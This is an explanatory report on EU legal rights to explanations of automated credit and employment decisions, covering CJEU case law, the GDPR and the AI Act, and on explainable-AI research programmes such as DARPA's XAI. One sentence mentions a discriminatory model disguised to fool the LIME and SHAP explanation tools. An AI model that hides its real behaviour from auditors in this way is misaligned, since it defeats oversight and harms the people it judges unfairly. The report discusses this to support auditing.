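Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies, so it can be unclear whether the lender or the agency has made the decision. In a German case, a lender refused a loan to someone with a poor rating from the agency SCHUFA. The person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

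The Court of Justice of the EU, which interprets EU law for national courts, rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, nobody would have to explain the refusal, because the agency that calculated the score would not be responsible for the decision and the lender might not know how the score was calculated.

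The court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score. Suppose a bank's employees can overrule the model but do so in only 3 of 1,000 cases. The bank would struggle to show that the employees were really making the decisions. If they overruled it in 300 cases and could give their reasons, the bank would have a much better argument. The bank's records of past decisions could therefore determine whether a refused applicant has these rights.

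### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused to give or extend a contract costing 10 euros a month to a customer known as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

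CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order, citing trade secrecy. It had told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court ruled that this explanation was not enough. The agency provided nothing further, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had complied.

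CK went back to court. There were clear signs that the agency's information was false, because the score it had disclosed showed very good credit standing and so could not explain why the operator had refused her.

The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
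- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

An invented customer shows what each item would contribute. Suppose that an agency uses three factors and that its formula is their average.

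| Factor | Customer's data | Range with the same value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 24 | 18 to 25 | 20 |
| Address | District B | Districts A to C | 30 |
| Time at address | 8 months | Under a year | 10 |

The average is 20. The customer can check this calculation and correct any false entry, and she can see that moving from District B to District C would not help. But she can't tell from her own figures whether the agency uses this formula. The list of scores is meant to let her check this. A 19-year-old who has just moved to District A should also score 20. If the list gives that person 70, the explanation is false or incomplete.

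### What the Court of Justice decided

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires. The judges compared the GDPR's language versions, which are all equally authentic. The Dutch text requires useful information and the Romanian relevant information, while the English "meaningful" can refer to both intelligibility and value. The judges treated these senses as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that can be translated as "procedure" and "principles", and the ruling uses both.

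The judges relied even more on the purpose of the right, because people who don't understand why a decision went against them can't properly use their right to contest it. The court therefore held that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The ruling largely vindicates the broad reading Selbst and Powles had defended, at least for solely automated decisions.

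An organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court added "and how they have been used". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The organisation must explain the calculation however complex it is.

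The expert's list would therefore not have been a sufficient explanation on its own. But the court did not rule that a formula is always useless. Most people could easily follow the average in the invented example, so an agency with a simple model could disclose the whole calculation in a sentence. An agency with a large neural network has to find another way to give an accurate and readable account, which is technically much harder.

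The court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, although a bank that picks just one alternative can leave out the most revealing ones. The court's wording allows a national judge to ask for several variations, including changes to the customer's address or sex.

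The words "actually applied" matter most for faithfulness, because they mean an agency can't comply by giving a plausible account of how scores usually work. If CK's real assessment differed from the favourable one the agency had disclosed, the agency must explain the difference. However, the court did not give CK a right to everything she would need to test the explanation. She can check her own data, but not necessarily the list of other people's scores, which contains their personal data.

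An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A company can no longer refuse an explanation simply by calling its model secret, although the customer may have to rely on a judge who has seen material that she has not.

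The judgment came more than five years after CK won her first case, and it left the Vienna court to decide what she should receive. Few people would persist that long over a phone contract, so the right's usefulness will depend heavily on whether authorities enforce it without years of litigation.

### An explanation, but not a defence

The court in CK's case recognised a right to an explanation, but not to a justification. Suppose an agency writes to CK, "You received a low score because you are 24 and live in a district where many people don't pay their bills." If this is true and complete, it may satisfy Article 15. The agency does not have to say why a phone company should hold her neighbours' debts against her, but she can use the explanation to object to this.

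The court did quote earlier official guidance that organisations should tell people the "rationale" behind a decision or the criteria for it. A rationale could include a defence of the criteria, but the guidance lists the two as alternatives. Other parts of the GDPR require something like a justification, since an organisation must be able to show that it processes data lawfully and fairly, but it does not have to show this in its answer to a refused customer.

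*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate, and that "explanation" in law should be interpreted broadly to include justification. This would help an applicant who knows what lowered her score and wants to know whether it should have. But if a justification could count as an explanation, the bank could send her a letter citing her debt ratio even though its model never calculated that ratio. It would be safer to treat explanation and justification as separate duties, so that the bank would have to disclose what it did and also defend it.

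### Information passed along a chain

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer, such as a bank, to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider, the company that builds the system, must supply instructions that cover its capabilities and limitations. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that Article 13 concerns the deployer's understanding. The bank's applicants have no right under it to see the instructions.

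Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But those people may not learn from general training when to overrule the system, which is what professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment wanted to know.

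Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system is used to make or support decisions about them. Annex III lists the Act's high-risk uses, including credit scoring and recruitment. According to *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), the notice covers the system's purpose and the types of decision involved. The duty is modest, but people who don't know that a model was used to assess them have little reason to ask how the assessment was made.

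The chain is longer if the system contains a language model. In an example from *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a model's developer gives documentation to the organisation that builds the recruitment software, such as a bank. That organisation gives instructions to a human resources department, which informs job applicants. The department must be ready to explain its decisions, but it depends on information from companies further up the chain, which may have gaps. The department might try to fill these gaps by asking the model why it rejected someone, but the experiments on self-explanations show that the answer could be fluent and wrong.

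Banks that assess people's creditworthiness must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. This is the closest these provisions come to requiring that a system be justified in advance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that many uses with comparable consequences for fairness, such as employment management, do not trigger the duty. The Act also does not entitle customers who are refused credit to a copy of the assessment.

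Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), chatbots must disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious. Providers must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text so that software can detect them, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. People must also be told when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data. Fines for breaches can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A customer told by the bank's chatbot that she had been refused would therefore know she was talking to a machine, but Article 50 would not help her find out why the bank made that decision.

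### What Article 86 gives an affected person

Lawmakers added a right to an explanation late in the drafting of the AI Act. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, entitles affected persons to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played and the "main elements of the decision".

The deployer must have based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law may provide exceptions.

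The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, which is the main advantage over the GDPR. If an employee signed the loan refusal after looking at the score, the bank would still have to explain what part the score played. An adequate answer might be, "The model estimated your risk of default at 0.8. Our staff refuse applications above 0.5 unless the file shows an exceptional reason, and the employee found none." The applicant would learn that staff had some discretion and that she could try to show an exceptional reason.

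The phrase "main elements of the decision" is less precise than the test in CK's case. A bank might list "your credit score and your income" and consider that enough. The applicant could argue that this explanation is not meaningful because it treats the score as a single element, and the score is the part she can't understand. The Court of Justice's reasoning supports her, but it concerned the GDPR, not Article 86. Article 86 also gives her no right to contest the decision or have someone review it.

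### Whether Article 86 already applies

Regulation 2026/1744 changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. It left the start of Article 50 at 2 August 2026, but gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. It moved the start of the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These contain Articles 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, with the Act's other remedies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026, so people appear to have had the right to an explanation under Article 86 since then.

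But Article 86 applies only to decisions based on a high-risk system, and the regulation delayed Article 6, which makes the uses listed in Annex III high-risk. A bank can therefore argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also concludes that, in practice, the reach of Article 86 follows the timetable for high-risk systems.

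An applicant should not count on Article 86 before December 2027. She could reply to the bank that Annex III, which lists credit scoring, is already in the Act, and that lawmakers chose which sections to delay and did not choose this one. That reply is reasonable, but the bank has the better argument, because on her reading deployers would have to explain systems before Article 13 required providers to give them the information.

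Some people may have to wait longer because, under the Act's transitional rule, a high-risk system already on the market before the start date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas adds that further units of the same type can also benefit as long as the design stays the same. The rule exempts operators from the whole Act, not only Chapter III, so it seems to cover Article 86 too. A bank that installed its model in 2026 might claim the exemption for years, though it could face a dispute over whether regular retraining changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

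### Lending and platform work

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives consumers who apply for credit stronger rights. These apply whenever a lender's assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if an employee makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal. When it refuses a loan, the lender must tell her if it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

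The directive required member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, so the loan applicant does not have to wait for the AI Act. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and may therefore add little for people applying for ordinary consumer loans. It would matter more to job applicants, who have no equivalent directive.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. They can demand an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and the platform must give them a contact person to discuss the facts and reasons with. If the platform restricts or closes a worker's account or refuses payment, it must provide written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. A human must make any decision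 to restrict, suspend or close an account. Workers can request a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain | Review on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied | Yes, if the decision relies on contract or consent |
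| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on most Annex III systems, with serious effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessments that involve automated processing | The assessment, and the logic and effect of the processing | Yes |
| Platform Work Directive | Made or supported by an automated system | An explanation, with written reasons for the most serious decisions | Yes |

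The platform rules come closest to requiring a justification. Suppose a platform suspends a courier because software has flagged "unusual routes". The platform could explain the suspension by saying that the routes triggered the flag. But if the courier tells the contact person about a road closure, the platform has to give a reasoned reply within two weeks. If it maintains the suspension, it has to say why the routes still warrant it. Two weeks is a long time to go without income, but CK waited much longer.

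### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate package of changes to EU data law that would amend Article 22 of the GDPR. The article would state that solely automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

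The proposal would also make it easier to rely on the contract exception. Today, a customer can argue that full automation is not necessary for a loan contract if a bank employee could have made the decision. Under the proposal, the bank could automate the decision even if a person could make it equally well.

The right to an explanation would remain under this change. For decisions made under the contract exception, people would still have the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision, and Article 15 would still apply. But banks could fully automate more decisions, so more people would depend on these safeguards.

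A less noticed part of the package could affect explanations more directly. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. Someone who requests the logic of a decision in order to prepare a discrimination claim might then face a dispute about her motives. Drafts from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, appear to focus instead on abusive intent that the organisation can demonstrate. One example in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, is a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit.

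The governments' position on Article 22 has shifted. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise because it seemed to drop the change to the article's structure. The May draft appears to describe Article 22 as a right again, while keeping the point about contracts. The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's account, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22.

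The European Parliament still has to adopt its own position. A draft report from June largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament should settle its position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations with the governments can begin only after that, so the existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

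### Standards for testing an explanation

Words such as "meaningful", "clear" and "sufficiently transparent" leave companies unsure what to do and inspectors unsure what to check. Under the AI Act, European technical standards are supposed to provide the detail. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, systems that follow the standard are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The draft CEN-CENELEC framework that deals with logging also covers transparency and human oversight.

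The Commission originally proposed that the high-risk duties start only after it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this in favour of fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late, in which case providers would have to interpret the law's general wording themselves.

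The international technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes approaches to making AI systems explainable, and the international standard ISO/IEC 12792 sets out a common list of the information that transparency may involve. These documents help a bank and its supplier use the same terms, but a bank could adopt both and still send an applicant an explanation that misstates what lowered her score.

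The European standards also leave out the explanation that a deployer owes under Article 86, because the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements for high-risk systems, such as Articles 13 and 14. A software company could prove that its instructions meet the standard, but there would be no test for the bank's letter. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes documentation that providers could supply under Article 13 and deployers could use to build their explanations. This would give the bank better material for its letter, but someone would still have to check the letter itself.

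The judgment in CK's case suggests two things such a check could measure. An inspector could test whether a letter describes the procedure "actually applied" by rerunning the model with the changes that the letter mentions. The inspector could test whether the letter is intelligible by asking people without technical training to read it and say which data counted against the applicant. A bank might pass one test and fail the other, so a standard would need a separate pass mark for each.

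## Research programmes on explanation and what they delivered

An inspector running those two tests would rely on methods that governments have paid researchers to develop over the past decade. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran one large programme, while the European Union funded many smaller projects.

### DARPA's programme for analysts and operators

DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the website for the programme's software toolkit. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the two kinds of user the programme was meant to help. An intelligence analyst receives alerts, many of them false, from software that searches huge amounts of video and text, and has to decide which alerts to pursue. An operator sends an autonomous vehicle on missions and has to decide when to rely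 on it. The programme aimed to explain the systems to these users, but not to explain anything to the people in the video.

Eleven teams from universities and companies built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Clancey lists his work for the twelfth team in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. He did that work more than thirty years after pointing out that MYCIN couldn't justify its rule about tetracycline.

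DARPA assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to explain, and funded three approaches to this problem. Some teams modified neural networks so that they learned features people could name. For example, a team led by Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could call an object a bicycle "because it has two wheels and handlebars". Other teams built models with a readable structure, and still others experimented on a finished model from the outside, as LIME does.

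Gunning and Aha insisted that the quality of an explanation could be measured only by testing it on people. They planned to compare four conditions: the new system with its explanations, the same system without them, the same system with partial explanations, and a standard system that explained nothing. Comparing the first two separates the effect of the explanations from any effect of changing the model. The researchers would measure whether users were satisfied, whether they could predict the system's behaviour in new situations, how well they did the task, and whether they knew when to trust the system. This design was better than those of many later studies, though it had no group that received an uninformative explanation.

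### What the programme found

*Explainable AI (XAI)* summarised the results as the programme ended. Turek, who wrote it, was a DARPA programme manager and a co-author of the programme's published retrospective. The user studies had 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of whom took part unsupervised, for instance through an online marketplace for small tasks. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases.

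That last finding is hard to reconcile with the results for logic questions in the study by Bansal and colleagues, where explanations made people more likely to follow bad advice. The difference may depend on whether users can recognise an error once they see the reasons for it, as most people could with the book reviews.

Some of the programme's successes were narrower than they sound. One team explained a classifier's diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing radiologists similar images from its training data. The radiologists became better at predicting the classifier's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. This is good evidence that they understood the classifier, but not that they would treat patients better. Another team used explanation methods to check whether a classifier was using the right part of a picture. This raised its accuracy on types of aircraft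 from 87.5% to 88.9% without any user needing to see an explanation.

The most suggestive result came from Berkeley, where researchers let users advise a self-driving car through written rules, which supplied knowledge that its training had missed. According to Turek, this advice raised trust significantly more than explanations alone did. Trust is a weak measure, but the loan applicant would probably also rather correct the bank's model than have it explained to her.

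### Why one team stopped looking for the best explanation

*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) is an unusually frank account of the work of a team at Oregon State University. The team began with a simple game in which an AI-controlled tank chose which of four areas to attack. They asked 124 people to predict each of 14 decisions, then showed them what the AI chose. One group got no explanation. Others saw a map of what the AI had focused on, a chart of the rewards it expected from each option, or both.

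At the end, participants described how the AI worked. Only those who had seen both the map and the chart gave significantly better descriptions than the group with no explanation. In every group, predictions varied greatly from one decision to the next, and participants showed no sign of improving with practice.

The researchers suspected that people couldn't make sense of the AI because it lacked a coherent model of the game. They built a second AI, for a version of the strategy game StarCraft II, that predicted the consequences of its options several moves ahead and displayed them as a branching diagram. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who saw these predictions made 48 remarks about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw a version without look-ahead.

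The users still had to work out for themselves how to examine an AI. So the team gave them a procedure, adapted from the reviews that the US Army has held after exercises since the 1970s. A user writes down what should happen next, watches what does happen, describes it, looks at the explanation, says why the AI acted as it did, and notes what to change. In a final experiment, everyone saw the same explanations, but only some followed the procedure. Those who did found more of the AI's real flaws and raised fewer false alarms.

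All the participants in the final experiment were experienced players of such games, so it is uncertain how widely the result applies. But it agrees with the experiments on apartment prices, where making an estimate first also helped people correct the model. A bank could try this at almost no cost by having employees write down their own decision before they see the model's score.

### European money

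The EU's research programmes, Horizon 2020 and its successor Horizon Europe, paid for a wider range of work with less central direction. One of the largest bodies of published results comes from a project called simply XAI, which the European Research Council funded until September 2025. Its final report appears in CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*. (CORDIS is the EU's public database of research projects.)

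The project's main method, LORE, explains a decision with rules instead of weights. Like LIME, it runs the model on variations of the real case, but it then trains a small decision tree to imitate the results. The branch that the real case follows becomes the reason, and nearby branches with a different outcome become the counterfactuals. If the bank approves only people with both a steady income and a settled address, an applicant with neither might be told, "Refused because you have no steady income. With a steady income and a settled address, you would have been approved." Both sentences are true, but the tree could just as well have checked the address first, and the explanation would then have given her address as the reason.

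The project reported producing about 150 publications, 14 doctoral theses and a software library. It also tested trust in AI advice among more than 200 health professionals. The publication count is limited evidence of what the funding achieved, because it doesn't show whether a patient or a borrower ever used one of these explanations.

Another Horizon 2020 project, NL4XAI, trained 11 young researchers to build systems that explain themselves in ordinary language. Its description in CORDIS overstates EU law, which it says gives people a right to an explanation of decisions affecting them, whoever or whatever makes them. The EU also supported CHIST-ERA, a network of national funders, which chose explainable machine learning as a topic for one of its joint calls, according to CORDIS.

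Horizon Europe mixed explanation with other goals. EVENFLOW's *Meet the TrustWorthy AI Cluster* lists nine projects from a 2021 call. URJC's *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI* (2021) gives the expected EU contribution as 4 million euros per project. Some projects were clearly about explanation, such as TUPLES, which works on planning and scheduling, while others, such as SustainML, were mainly about saving energy. The call's budget therefore does not show how much Europe spent on explanation.

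The next call was more focused but smaller. The European Commission had planned to spend 30 million euros on "explainable and robust AI" but cancelled that call in November 2023, according to Ideal-ist's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*. Dham's *Explainable & Robust AI* gives the replacement call's budget as 15 million euros, with about 7.5 million for each project.

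Researchers submitted 131 proposals. DevelopmentAid's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)* (2024) reproduces the results, in which 92 proposals passed the quality threshold and together requested 673 million euros, about 45 times the budget. The Commission selected three, with a cut-off of 15 points, the highest possible score. Competition this fierce leaves a lot to chance, because an excellent project could be rejected over half a point from one reviewer. It also shows that research was limited by a shortage of money rather than of researchers with plans.

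One of the winners is AIXPERT, which has partners in Greece and several other countries. According to CORDIS, it will build a platform of AI agents that wraps around other AI models and explains them consistently, whatever their design. It plans trials in fields including recruitment and healthcare, so its explanations could eventually reach the people affected by decisions. But fluent guesses are hardest to tell from faithful reports when language models explain another model, so the trials will need to test whether the explanations are faithful.

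HaDEA manages these grants, and its *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026) still described the tests of AIXPERT and five other projects as future work in June 2026. The six projects have little in common. For example, EXTRA-BRAIN is building networks modelled on the brain in the hope that they will be easier to explain, which is far from obvious because brains are also hard to interpret. FAITH is developing a way to assess whether an AI system is trustworthy at every stage from data preparation to daily use.

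More recent funding leans towards using AI in research. ERA Portal Austria's *European Commission adopts main Horizon Europe Work Programme for 2026–2027* (2025) highlights a 90-million-euro call for trustworthy AI in science. Scientists who use a model to search for new materials need to know when to believe it but, unlike loan applicants, they can usually test its suggestions in a laboratory.

### What researchers say is still unsolved

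Researchers have also published their own agendas. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) brought together computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and others, who agreed on 27 open problems in nine categories. Two years after DARPA had finished a programme built around evaluation, they wrote that it was still unclear how to evaluate explanations, how to use the field's basic terms, and how explanation relates to trustworthiness.

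In one of their examples, a model classifies a photograph of a 20-year-old as "young adult", and an attribution method highlights the teeth. The reader is left to guess whether the model responded to the whiteness of the teeth or to the smile. A bank's letter has the same problem if it lists "address" as a factor but doesn't specify what about the address mattered.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, sets out an agenda for studying neural networks from the inside. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it. This standard is demanding and useful because it excludes plausible explanations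 that predict nothing.

They divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. They consider all three unsolved. To make testing easier, they suggest practising on networks whose workings researchers already know and agreeing on common benchmarks.

These agendas differ in whom they would help and in what they would accept as success.

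| Agenda | Mainly serves | How it would measure success | Place of justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA programme (Gunning and Aha) | Operators and analysts | Experiments on users' understanding, performance and trust | Explanations should justify outputs to the user |
| 2024 EU call (CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)*) | Users | Indicators and benchmarks that each project proposes | Systems should respect ethical principles and fundamental rights |
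| Longo and colleagues | Everyone with a stake in a system | Unsettled, and itself an open problem | Banks find it hard to justify what their models infer |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Developers, and people who monitor or audit AI | Predicting and controlling a network's behaviour | Not among the five goals they list |

The word "justify" appears in several of these documents, but it rarely means showing that a decision was right under a stated norm. In Gunning and Aha's diagram of the process, a system gives "an explanation to the user that justifies" its recommendation, as if explaining a recommendation automatically justified it. Longo and colleagues mention justification when discussing a refused loan, but their point is that banks struggle to give stable and trustworthy explanations. Turek comes closer, noting that regulators want patterns of decisions to be "defensible" and to meet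 legal requirements. The 2018 panel had asked for decisions that were "transparent, explained and justified", and most of the research money since then has gone to explanation.

Affected persons get even less attention. In its 2024 call, the Commission sought systems that explain their conclusions in a way that is meaningful "to the user", but the user of a credit model is the bank rather than the person applying for credit.

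### Where the effort should go

Researchers disagree about which kind of work deserves the most support, partly because they have different systems in mind. A method that suits a credit model with twenty inputs may fail on a language model, and vice versa.

The case for explaining existing models is mainly practical. Organisations already use opaque models, often bought from suppliers who won't redesign them, and an applicant refused by a bank this month can't wait for it to replace its software. Methods such as LORE and SHAP need only the ability to run the model. The XAI project's researchers argue that a model's rule is usually simple near any one case, even if it is complicated overall. That is often true, but nobody can tell from the explanation alone whether it is true in a particular applicant's case.

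Supporters of readable models, such as Cynthia Rudin, reply that most of this work would be unnecessary if organisations chose better models to begin with. DARPA assumed that accuracy and explainability conflict, based on a graph that Gunning and Aha themselves call "notional", meaning that it did not plot measurements. For tabular data, the conflict is often small. But Longo and colleagues note that keeping a decision tree simple while matching an opaque model's accuracy remains an open problem, and they think banks struggle to justify even the output of their simpler, transparent models. Readability also has no obvious equivalent for a system that writes text. Researchers are trying to extend it, for example with networks that must first identify concepts people have named and then base the decision only on those.

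Research on the internal workings of large models starts from the fact that machines may solve problems in ways nobody would guess. Sharkey and colleagues describe image models that recognised elephants by the texture of their hide instead of their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Researchers discovered only afterwards that a small network had learned a type of addition by using a technique from wave analysis. The fish model would have done well in a test on ordinary photographs but failed on fish photographed in the sea. Studying its mechanism could have let researchers predict this failure, and no other approach offers as much for models that act in situations their developers never tested.

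This knowledge is still scarce, and its basic assumptions keep changing. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that individual neurons were not a natural unit for decomposing networks, but by the autumn of 2026 several groups had evidence that they often are. The Commission stated in its 2024 call that current methods normally can't explain why a generative system produced a given output. Circuit tracing has since partly explained some outputs, but the statement remains broadly correct.

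A fourth group would fund testing and auditing, with or without explanations. People mostly care about how a system treats them and how often it is wrong, and an auditor can measure both directly. Auditors can also use records of real decisions to expose a discriminatory model disguised to fool LIME and SHAP. Alex London's comparison with drug trials supports this view.

Tests need a right answer to compare with, however, and many decisions don't have one. Turek addresses this problem in the second half of the presentation. Experienced radiologists outline the same brain tumour differently, so it makes little sense to judge a program against any one of them. He proposes giving the same difficult scenarios to the AI and a group of trusted decision-makers, and calculating how closely the AI's pattern of choices matches theirs. This is closer to justification than most work on explanation, because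 it measures decisions against a standard that people can inspect and dispute. The standard itself would still need to be defended, because if the bank's most respected loan officers had always marked down applicants from one district, a model that did the same would get an excellent score.
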